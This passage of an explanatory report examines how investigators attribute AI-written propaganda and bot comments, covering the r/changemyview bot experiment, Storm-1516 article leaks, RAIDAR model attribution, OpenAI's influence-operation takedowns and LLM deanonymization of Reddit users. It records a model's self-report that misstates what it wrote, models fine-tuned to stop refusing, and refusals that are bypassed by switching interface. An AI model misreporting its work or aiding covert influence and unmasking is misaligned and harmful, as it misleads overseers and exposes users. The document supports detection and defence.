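Jaidka and Ahmed found that the bots' comments were long and unusually uniform in length. The median was 226 words, and half of the comments had between 200 and 256. In *ARGUS* (2026), which uses the forum's threads from 2013 to 2015, the median comment has 59 words and the mean is 99. The *ARGUS* figures probably include short replies deep in a thread, which would exaggerate the difference in length. But it would still be odd for 33 unrelated people to write comments so similar in length.

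The bots also argued differently from people. They claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity in about 43% of their comments, appealed to outside sources such as laws or research in 75%, and disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority, and that agreement and disagreement were about equally common. Jaidka and Ahmed call these differences the bots' "discursive signature".

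This comparison is indirect because a Llama model labelled the bots' comments and the human figures come from different threads. The rule that direct replies must challenge the post may also explain some of the disagreement. Comparing the bots with people who replied to the same posts would be a fairer test.

The archive doesn't list which model or condition produced each comment, so it can't be used to determine how well the fine-tuned model imitated the forum. With those labels, a researcher could check whether a community classifier attributed the fine-tuned model's comments to the forum more often than it did the other comments. The Zurich researchers presumably had the labels, but they have said they will not use the data again.

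### When the imitated forum is also the target

A perfect community classifier would attribute the fine-tuned model's comments to r/changemyview, but an investigator would already know the community because the comments were posted there.

The classifier's answer wouldn't help to find the bots either. The 13 surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averages 7,000, so bots wrote about 0.2% of the comments. If the classifier attributed bots' and members' comments to the forum at the same rate, about 0.2% of the comments it attributed to the forum would also be from bots.

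An imperfect imitation would help the investigator slightly. But even if the classifier assigned the bots' comments to another forum 1.5 times as often as members' comments, members would still have written more than 99 in 100 of the comments assigned elsewhere. Pooling each account's comments would help. So would account features unrelated to language, which Reddit may have used to catch the first 21 accounts.

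The forum's name also does not narrow down who the operator is. Anyone can read r/changemyview's comments and see which ones earned deltas, so an advertiser or a foreign government could have built much the same model as the researchers.

Community attribution would be more useful if the same accounts also posted elsewhere. If an account on r/personalfinance kept writing like the prize-winning arguments on r/changemyview, the mismatch would be a clue to the text its operator had used for training. It could equally mean that a regular member of r/changemyview had started posting on r/personalfinance.

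## Tracing Storm-1516 and operations run through ChatGPT

The Zurich experiment became public because the researchers reported it, but propagandists don't report their own operations. Investigators therefore work from the published text or from records the operators left with an AI company. They had mostly text for the pro-Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, and records for two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026.

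VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, documented 77 operations by Storm-1516 up to March 2025. Much of the material appears on CopyCop, a network of websites made to look like news outlets. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, identified at least 200 new sites. Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for the same network, while VIGINUM treats them as separate Russian operations that sometimes overlap. Investigators can therefore agree that a site is Russian but disagree about which operation it belongs to.

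*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, August 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 real press articles from the same twelve months. The publisher of *Ouest-France*, a newspaper the campaign had impersonated, supplied the real articles. Many of the fake sites were already going offline, so the researchers collected what they could still reach.

These texts are news-style articles averaging 250 tokens, and they imitate the French press rather than comments from an online community. The study therefore provides evidence about detection and generator attribution, but very little about community attribution.

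### Instructions left in the articles

A language model sometimes adds remarks about its instructions to the text it was asked for, and a careless operator may publish both. Icard and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to check every article for such remarks. It found them in 238 articles, 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about the instructions or the source text | 115 | "Note: The original article does not mention Macron..." |
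| A role the model had adopted | 81 | An expert with "over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English | 42 | "But may be que" |

The counts are approximate because nobody checked the flags against human judgements. Stray English is the weakest of the three. One of the researchers' examples is "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", which is also a stock phrase in website sign-up forms.

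The articles could be synthetic even without a leak. Most of the adopted roles were on a single site, and excluding them, about 6% of articles had a leak. At that rate, a site with ten synthetic articles would have a 54% chance of showing no leaks.

The most informative leak is a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell and Jeffrey Epstein. In it, the model reports on how it followed each instruction. The operator had told it to:

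1. extract the article from the source page
2. rewrite it in French
3. change the wording but keep the substance and the people
4. leave out any mention of other media
5. condemn President Macron
6. condemn President Zelensky
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership
8. focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentioned them
9. write positively about Putin
10. avoid writing about people the source didn't mention.

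A journalist is very unlikely to have written this checklist by accident, so this article is almost certainly synthetic. The checklist also reveals the operator's political aims, which a classifier could only have estimated. But it doesn't identify the generator, since many models can follow such a list, and those aims are only a hint about who the operator is.

The model's checklist is good evidence of what the operator asked for, but not of what the model wrote. It describes the article as condemning Macron and quotes the words "We firmly oppose" as proof. In the published article, those words introduce a rejection of conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears.

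Icard and colleagues also looked for signs that the same instructions shaped the other articles. On average, 32% of the sentences in a press article contained a quotation, compared with 11% on the fake sites. The researchers connect this gap to the fourth instruction, but the instruction explains only part of it, because newspapers mostly quote people, not other media.

The fake articles also scored lower on a measure of objectivity, 0.55 against 0.74, which fits the instructions to condemn and praise. The difference held for 19 of 20 topics, all except the Epstein scandal, which was the topic of the article with the checklist. But human propagandists would probably write less objectively than the press too. The note about Macron's absence from a source is better evidence that the operator reused the instructions, because the model had no other obvious reason to mention him.

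### Sentences shared between articles

After removing duplicates, Icard and colleagues counted how many sentences each article shared with another in the same collection. Nearly 10% of the fake sites' articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of articles in the real press. For a fake article of median length (14 sentences), more than half means at least eight identical sentences.

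The overlap between articles is better evidence of a common source than of machine generation, though the researchers treat it as a second sign of the latter. People can copy paragraphs between sites without a language model, and real newspapers reprint agency reports. The overlap helps an investigator decide which articles to group together, but, as in any pool of posts, copies add little new evidence about who or what wrote them.

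### How RAIDAR works

Recorded Future had already found evidence that CopyCop's operators run language models on their own machines. It judged that they were "likely" using Dolphin and Lexi, two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that are fine-tuned so that they no longer refuse requests. It also listed Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B as a likely candidate.

Icard and colleagues tested this attribution with RAIDAR, a detection method that Mao and colleagues published in 2024. RAIDAR measures how much a language model changes a text when rewriting it. The model tends to replace wording that it would be unlikely to generate, so it changes less in text from the same model or a similar one. An investigator needs only the rewritten text, not the model's internal probabilities.

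The similarity between the original and the rewrite is

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text)

where "edits" is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Here are two invented sentences:

| Original | Rewrite | Edits | Longer text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: "The plan will harm the economy." | "The plan will hurt the economy." | 2 | 31 characters | 0.94 |
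| Organic: "Well, the plan will hurt us all." | "The plan will hurt us all." | 7 | 32 characters | 0.78 |

In the first sentence, the model replaces two letters of "harm". In the second, it deletes "Well", the comma and the space, and capitalises the next letter. A single sentence can't show that text is synthetic, but the average similarity over thousands of articles should be higher for synthetic text.

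Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite every article in both collections. Each model used seven prompts, such as "Polish this text in French", and the researchers averaged the results. If one of the suspected models had written the fake articles, it should have changed them less than it changed the press articles.

| Rewriting model | Suspected beforehand | Articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|
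| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Fake sites |
| Dolphin | Yes | Fake sites |
| Lexi | Yes | Fake sites |
| Mistral 7B | No | Fake sites, by the largest margin |
| Zephyr 7B | No | Fake sites |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | Real press |

### Why the test points to a group of models

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but so did two that nobody had suspected. An investigator who chose the model with the largest margin would have named Mistral. Zephyr's result adds little independent support for Mistral because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

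Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators used the Llama 3 family and possibly the Mistral family. The operators may have used both, but model families can also share a style, and RAIDAR was originally designed only to separate synthetic text from organic text. A model may change the fake articles less simply because a language model wrote them, even one from another family.

Gemma's result is another reason for caution. It changed the real French press articles less than the fake ones, even though it didn't write the real ones. Something other than authorship must therefore affect the scores, possibly quotations. The press articles contain about three times as many, so Gemma would change them less if it leaves quoted words alone.

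The overall difference is also small. Whether an article came from a fake site or the press accounted for about 2% of the variation in articles' average scores. If the scores followed bell curves, a random fake article would score higher than a random press article about 58% of the time. This calculation combines all seven rewriting models, including Gemma, so the best single model may do better. Still, the test is far more useful for a large collection than for a single article.

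Identifying one fine-tuned version would be even harder. Llama 3.1, Dolphin and Lexi are closely related, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests may not much change how it writes a French news article. The model that wrote the text may also be a version that nobody tested. Each model took an average of 95.5 hours on a data-centre graphics card, so testing 100 versions on one card would take more than a year.

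A calibration experiment would show how finely RAIDAR can distinguish between models. Each of the seven models would write articles from the same sources, following the leaked checklist, and then rewrite the articles from all seven. If Dolphin changed Lexi's articles as little as its own, RAIDAR could not tell the two models apart. The experiment would also remove the differences in subject and purpose between the propaganda and the press.

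Even identifying the model with certainty would not identify the operator, because anyone can download these models. Linvill and Warren suspected that the 686 accounts were part of a domestic US campaign, and the operator of those accounts had also switched to a Dolphin model. The attribution of Storm-1516 to Russia rests on other evidence. VIGINUM used publicly available information to confirm that people and organisations close to the Russian government were involved. In May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) made the accusation official.

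### What OpenAI's records add

Operators who use ChatGPT send every prompt to OpenAI, while those who run a model on their own machines send none to an AI company. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two groups of accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

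The Russian group targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to unnamed superiors about their work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, writes that reports about wages, hiring and firing led OpenAI to conclude that the users probably controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank. Its local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

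As Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, those employees appear to have written much of the centre's material themselves. A perfect detector would have correctly classified such articles as human-written, and the operation would have remained hidden. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Linvill on the operators' use of AI as a shortcut: "in this case it helped get them caught."

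OpenAI's conclusions vary in strength. This table compares the evidence reported for each with what an outsider could check. The confidence column paraphrases OpenAI's wording as reported in the news. A VPN (virtual private network) hides a user's location.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dark Clark users were in Russia | Prompts mostly in Russian, sent through VPNs | Apparent | Nothing directly |
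| They controlled the Social Research Center | Internal reports on wages and staffing | Likely | The centre's articles, but not the reports |
| They worked for Politology, a Russian influence network | Frequent questions about it, and claims of credit for its past work | Not determined | Earlier investigations of Politology |
| They tricked schools in Peru | An internal report | The operators' own claim, with matching press coverage | A school event and news stories about it |
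| The Bogus Bylines users were in Iran | Prompts mostly in Persian, sent through VPNs | Apparent | Nothing directly |
| They were behind seven invented journalists | Articles and pitches edited or drafted in ChatGPT | Stated firmly | The published articles |
| They were a business working for a client | The pattern of activity | Consistent with the evidence | Nothing directly |

The language of the prompts is weak evidence of location, because people speak Russian and Persian in many countries. OpenAI presumably has other records, such as payment or device details, that could help locate a user behind a VPN. The news coverage doesn't explain how OpenAI located the users.

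### How far to trust the internal reports

The operators wrote their reports to impress their superiors, so they had a reason to exaggerate their results. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. They had less reason to invent a payroll, so the evidence that they controlled the think tank is more convincing than their claims of success.

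The Peruvian case is the easiest for outsiders to check, at least in part. The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish report on it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. These reports confirm the event and the reaction, but not who caused them. If a school kept the fake email, it could help confirm the operators' role.

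The operators' habit of taking false credit also weakens the link to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators claimed credit for activities previously linked to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI left open whether the operators belonged to Politology or were claiming someone else's work.

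Billing records could be stronger evidence. According to Lautman, the group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. The group did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. OpenAI could presumably compare the invoices with its own records, but outsiders cannot.

### Mass comments from Iran

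The Iranian operation is closer to what community attribution deals with, because its operators had ChatGPT write batches of social-media comments in English and Persian as well as polish long articles. The comments cast the United States as the aggressor, questioned whether Israel was a reliable ally and presented Iran as standing up to pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

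The comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated them Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an influence operation's reach from 1 to 6. It rated the articles Category 4 and the whole Russian operation Category 5, the highest it had given.

Outsiders can look for the articles because each had a byline. NPR found one of the fake authors on the community pages of Daily Kos, a progressive US site. NBC News, which NPR cites, counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that Meta had already come across one of the names, "Michael Harrison", when it stopped an Iranian campaign in March.

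An anonymous comment is much harder to check. Suppose a researcher finds one that calls the United States the aggressor. A detector might correctly mark it as synthetic, and a classifier might correctly identify GPT as the generator. But many people use GPT, and American anti-war activists and supporters of the Iranian government might both write such a comment. The researcher can therefore infer little about the operator from the model or the comment's stance.

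OpenAI can look for the exact text that ChatGPT produced, which no style classifier can do. Suppose each word in a 20-word comment has, on average, a one in ten chance of following the words before it. The chance of someone else independently writing the same comment is then about 1 in 10²⁰. If the comment appears on X soon after a ChatGPT account generated it, the evidence linking the post to that account is very strong. A match on a common slogan of three or four words would be much weaker evidence, and an operator can break the match by rewriting the output before posting it.

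OpenAI has traced ChatGPT's output to published posts in other cases. Its *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation that generated batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted them on X. The operators wrote their prompts in Persian, but identifying the community that the accounts imitated would have pointed to the wrong country.

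Before OpenAI first disrupted the same operation in August 2024, its operators had been asking ChatGPT to rewrite other people's posted comments, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. This is an easy way to imitate a community. The rewritten comment keeps the original's subject and often its opinion, so a community classifier might correctly identify the forum the original came from. The generator would be harder to identify, since Modarres and colleagues found that a model's own style shows much less when it rewrites a given text.

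### Who can check an AI company's findings

Outsiders mostly have to trust OpenAI's description of the prompts, the internal reports and the users' locations, though another company with its own data can partly check it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. After OpenAI shared information about them, Meta found and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. This check was only partly independent because Meta started from OpenAI's information, but Meta could examine accounts that OpenAI couldn't see.

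The operators in that case told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. If it worked, the instruction would have misled anyone who studied only the posts, but OpenAI had a record of it, which was evidence against the operators. The institute disputed the reporting in an unsigned statement that did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. Anyone can compare that denial with the institute's website.

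Each company also sees only the use of its own models. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. If an operator planned a campaign with Claude, wrote the comments with ChatGPT and rewrote them with Llama on a private computer, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have a partial record, and neither would have the final text.

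### Fine-tuning on a target community

None of the reports on these operations describes a model fine-tuned on the posts of the community it was meant to influence. Dolphin and Lexi were fine-tuned to remove refusals, not to teach them the language of a forum. The operators who wrote comments with ChatGPT used prompting. The evidence that fine-tuning on a community's posts can work therefore comes from experiments, such as the one on r/changemyview, rather than from known campaigns.

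Operators may see little reason to train a model to imitate a forum. A model prompted with the forum's name already reproduces many of its opinions, and rewriting real comments requires no training. OpenAI has also found, over 30 operations in two and a half years, that campaigns tend to reach further when they get their content into real media than when they rely on fake social-media accounts.

But the known cases are also the easiest to discover. OpenAI finds operators who use its services, and the leaks on the CopyCop sites came from models that could follow a list of instructions and comment on it. A model like GPT-2, fine-tuned only to continue a forum's threads, would have no such instructions to leak.

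Where an operator fine-tunes a model would greatly affect attribution. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so fine-tuning it means uploading the training text to OpenAI or to a partner that hosts the model. If the uploaded file consisted of posts from one subreddit, the company that received it could identify the community without a classifier. An operator who fine-tunes Llama on a private computer doesn't have to send the file to anyone.

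## Naming Reddit users and blaming the wrong community

Investigators who can't get an operator's prompts or training files have only the published text. They may not need to train a classifier on it, because a general-purpose model can sometimes name the source from a single sample. *Frontier models need only one text*, dated 1 December 2026, tested how well models identify the person who wrote a text or the company whose model did.

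Each model received one text and a prompt, with no web access or writing samples. The test was open-set because the model had no list of candidates. It had to list clues with quotations, weigh them, and give an answer and a confidence level.

### Naming the company

For the company test, 34 models from 11 companies wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. This table shows how often four models named the right company.

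| Model giving the answer | Texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models (%) | Texts by the other eight companies' models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 |

The 98% in the paper's abstract is Opus 5.5's recall for the three largest companies. Precision was much lower. Fable 5.2 was right only 39% of the time when it named OpenAI and 51% when it named Anthropic, because it also attributed many texts from the smaller companies to them. The smaller companies supplied 21 of the 34 models, probably more than their share of everyday AI text, so precision may be higher in practice.

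The three best models attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had recognised 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's, but none of Kimi K3's. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output, which would explain the change. If an operator used Kimi K3 for a campaign, an investigator might therefore attribute the texts to Claude and ask Anthropic for records that don't exist, even if nobody had tried to mislead the investigator.

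### Naming the Reddit user

Desai and colleagues also collected 1,258 comments by 870 Reddit users in 32 subreddits, all posted after Opus 5.5's release in September 2026. Each comment had at least 200 words, and the researchers left out any that contained the commenter's username, linked to a personal page or disclosed something sensitive. The models had to identify each commenter by username, not real name.

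Fable 5.2 named the right user for 31% of comments and Opus 5.5 for 17%. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same subreddit over an earlier 12-month period:

| Earlier posts and comments | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 (%) | Opus 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1 | 18.4 |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6 | 29.0 |
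| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9 | 36.0 |

The 69% figure in the abstract applies only to the most active accounts, which wrote about one in eight of the comments. Opus 5.5 named none of the users who had no earlier activity in the subreddit, but this result is based on only 47 comments, so its true success rate for them could be as high as 6%.

The subreddit mattered too. Fable 5.2 named the user for 79% of comments on r/cpp, a programming forum, and 13% on r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums.

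Most Reddit comments are probably harder to trace than these because they are shorter. The median comment in the *ARGUS* data from r/changemyview has 59 words, below the 200-word minimum here. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

### Familiarity and stated confidence

The comments were new, so the models must have recognised users from what they had learned about them earlier. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they gave each model only a username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that user from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 44% of comments by users it rated 1.5 or higher, and 4% of comments by users it rated lower. The rating predicted success better than the user's posting activity did.

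More computation helps models identify less familiar users. On accounts that Fable 5.2 rated slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, it stayed between 88% and 90%. Someone willing to pay for a longer attempt may therefore be able to identify a user whom today's models usually miss.

A model's stated confidence can be used to decide which of its answers to take seriously, but it has to be interpreted separately for each model. Across Reddit comments, stories, papers and public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 stated at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Among answers that met the same threshold, 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's and 7% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's were right.

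Even at 87% accuracy, 13 of every 100 names would be wrong. The figure also comes mostly from human-written texts. The prompt told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, so a model given a bot's comment may name a real user who had nothing to do with it.

### Why rewriting protects only partly

A user could try to hide by having a model rewrite their comments. Desai and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit fell from 16.8% to 10.4%.

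One of the study's examples, a signed peer review, suggests why. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer partly from British spelling and slightly non-native syntax, and partly from the remark "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". Rewriting can remove the first two clues, but removing the third would change the review's content. A Reddit user's job, town or favourite argument would remain after rewriting for the same reason.

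A member who rewrites comments for privacy may become harder to name but also more likely to be mistaken for a bot. In a separate test on several kinds of text, Fable 5.2 classified the prose as AI-written in 81% of documents where a model had written or edited a person's ideas.

### Unmasking members while hunting for bots

Reddit already shows a username beside most comments, so naming the user matters mainly when someone posts from a second account. Suppose a moderator suspects that a new account is a bot and pastes one of its comments into a model. The model correctly identifies the writer as a long-standing member, who had opened the account to write about an illness. The moderator has then unintentionally exposed that member's medical history. If the model is wrong, the moderator may accuse an uninvolved member of running a fake account.

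It is unclear how often this would work. The comments in the study came from people's usual accounts, and people may write about different subjects, or more cautiously, on a second account. But a moderator has a list of active members, which should help. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a conference's list of reviewers, its accuracy on anonymous peer reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

A username can also lead to a real name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarized the posting histories of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, without names, links or other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web access. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find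 than people who try to stay anonymous. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test truly pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News or Reddit.

*What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who sees "a total erosion of the ability to write anonymously online" but adds that "not everyone should consider themselves deanonymized yet". The Reddit results support her second remark more than her first. Fable 5.2 was tested on a set of Reddit users and named only 26% of them at least once.

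### Dismissing real members as synthetic

People also mistake one another for machines. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads about this uncertainty, including one on r/Bumble, a dating forum, titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me". In May 2026, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI, but they didn't stand. The magazine *Granta* drew mockery for investigating them by asking Claude.

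*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a community whose members discuss whether media is AI-made. Discussion can correct a hasty accusation, but it can also spread one if early replies sway later ones.

A rare error can still produce mostly false accusations when bots are rare too. Suppose a forum has a million comments, of which 1,000 are synthetic. A classifier flags 27% of the synthetic comments, a figure borrowed from the 108-subreddit classifier's recall when it answered only if confident. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

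- 1,000 × 0.27 = 270 correct flags
- 999,000 × 0.001 = 999 false flags
- 270 ÷ (270 + 999) ≈ 21%

Real people would have written about four out of five flagged comments, even though the classifier correctly classified 99.9% of real people's comments. The next table shows how the share of correct flags changes with the two rates.

| Synthetic share of comments | False-alarm rate 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
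|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73% | 21% | 3% |
| 1% | 96% | 73% | 21% |
| 9% | More than 99% | 96% | 73% |

An investigator rarely knows which row applies. The 9% in the last row is the peak estimate from *Machines in the Crowd?*, which found synthetic text rare overall. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments. One detector could reliably detect only comments by GPT-4o, and the other only those by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The study compares types of community and doesn't estimate the overall share of synthetic comments.

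The column is also uncertain. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts (0.01%). But it flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that the detector Pangram had labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may have been synthetic, but if none were, the false-alarm rate was about 50 times as high on the recent articles. The test documents were also much longer than typical comments, and most came from models without the fine-tuning that makes imitations of social-media posts hard to detect.

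### When the imitated community takes the blame

Correctly identifying the community a text imitates can lead to a false accusation. If the Zurich researchers had used their fine-tuned model to post on another forum, a perfect classifier would still have attributed the posts to r/changemyview, and the other forum's moderators might have blamed r/changemyview's users, whose writing the model imitated.

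An operator could cause such a mistake deliberately. For example, someone who wants to discredit Forum A could fine-tune a model on its public posts and use the model to post insults on Forum B. If Forum B's moderators ran a community classifier on the insults, it would correctly output "Forum A". Moderators who then banned Forum A's members would be confusing community attribution with operator attribution.

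A better approach is to ask how likely each possible operator was to produce comments in Forum A's style. In this invented example, Forum A's members are the main suspects at first, but most of them would have disguised their style to avoid getting caught.

| Possible operator | Probability before the attribution | Chance of producing Forum A's style | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Forum A | 50% | 30% | 58% |
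| Someone framing Forum A | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| Anyone else | 40% | 5% | 8% |

The attribution barely strengthens the case against Forum A's members, but it more than triples the probability that someone is framing them. The result would change with other starting figures, so the moderators need some reason to suspect the members beyond the style of the comments.

### How convincing an imitation needs to be

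People have long imitated others to mislead investigators. Gupta and Ishihara cite the Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl cases, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in the victims' styles. Their experiment, run in December 2025 and January 2026, suggests that the language models of that time were bad at fooling a strict authorship test when they relied on prompts.

Each model received three reviews by an Amazon customer and had to imitate that customer in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if a measure of writing style placed it as close to the customer's reviews as two texts by the same person usually are. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0% for the other three models. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence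 matches with the examples, compared with 58 between the customers' own reviews.

The researchers had chosen the 100 customers with the most consistent styles, who should have been the easiest to imitate. Most of the models more closely imitated customers whose reviews were more consistent. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

Framing a community may be easier than these results suggest. The six models are about a year old, and the researchers didn't fine-tune any of them on a customer's writing. A community is also an easier target than a person, because its members vary and an imitation can resemble any of them. In a closed-set test, the imitation only has to be closer to Forum A than to the other candidates, so even a caricature might work. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text can fail a verification system and still deceive a reader who isn't looking closely.

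Newer models may be able to write comments that are wrongly attributed to specific people, at least well-known ones. For each of 565 users, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a subreddit and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. Of the 166 users it had rated familiar and had already identified from real comments, it named 74 (45%) from at least one imitation. Across all 565, it named 16%. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, it may have been recognizing its own idea of the user, and a different model or a human reader might not make the same mistake. But an investigator who used Opus 5.5 could end up blaming an innocent person.

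### What careful use can prevent

A defender of these methods could reply that the harms come from trusting single comments, and that better procedure would remove much of the problem. The base-rate example supports this. Suppose the million comments come from 50,000 accounts with 20 comments each, and the operator runs 50 of the accounts. If the moderators report only accounts with at least two flagged comments, they will catch about 49 of the 50 and wrongly report about 9 real members, which raises the share of correct reports from 21% to 84%.

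That calculation assumes that false alarms fall at random. If just 100 members write in a way that the classifier flags 10% of the time, the moderators will wrongly report about 61 of them as well, and only 41% of the reports will be correct. Moderators could check for this by running the classifier on the accused member's posts from before ChatGPT's release in 2022. If it flags those too, the member's normal style is probably the cause. The moderators should remove any dates from the posts first, because Opus 5.5 sometimes treats an old date as evidence that a person wrote the text.

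Abstaining also helps, but less when the true source is probably missing from the candidates. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses in their tests to carry over to ordinary profiles if the system is well calibrated. They also note that any guess is probably wrong if the user is very unlikely to be among the candidates. This is the case when someone compares a bot's comment with a list of forum members.

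Moderators can look for bots without asking a model who wrote a comment, and AI companies can make their models more likely to refuse that question. When the researchers asked Fable 5.2 directly which user had written each of 500 Reddit comments, it declined 443 times through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but only 77 times through the interface that developers use to build their own software. Most refusals mentioned the risk of naming the wrong person. Stronger refusals would protect Reddit users from people who are casually curious, but a determined investigator could switch to a model that answers.

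The reply is therefore right about investigators who follow such a procedure. It offers little protection from an angry member with a chatbot, or from readers who take "imitates Forum A" to mean "Forum A did it". The second problem depends partly on how investigators word their findings. "Bots from r/wallstreetbets attacked our forum" makes a claim about origin that no community classifier can support. A better notice, with invented figures, would be:

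> Last week, 40 new accounts posted 800 comments here. Our detector flagged 180 of those comments, compared with 2 of 800 comments by long-standing members. We then ran a classifier covering 108 subreddits on the flagged comments. It classified 60 with confidence, 45 of them as r/wallstreetbets. A language model probably wrote many of these comments, imitating r/wallstreetbets or a similar forum outside the 108. Anyone can copy r/wallstreetbets' public posts, so this is not evidence that its members were involved. We don't know which model wrote the comments or who ran the accounts.

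The comparison with long-standing members shows how often the detector raises false alarms on that forum. The number of confident answers shows that the classifier abstained on two thirds of the flagged comments. The notice names no accounts because some may belong to real newcomers. The moderators can send the list to Reddit, which can check it against login records. A claim about the operator would need evidence of that kind, such as the internal staffing reports in OpenAI's Russian case.
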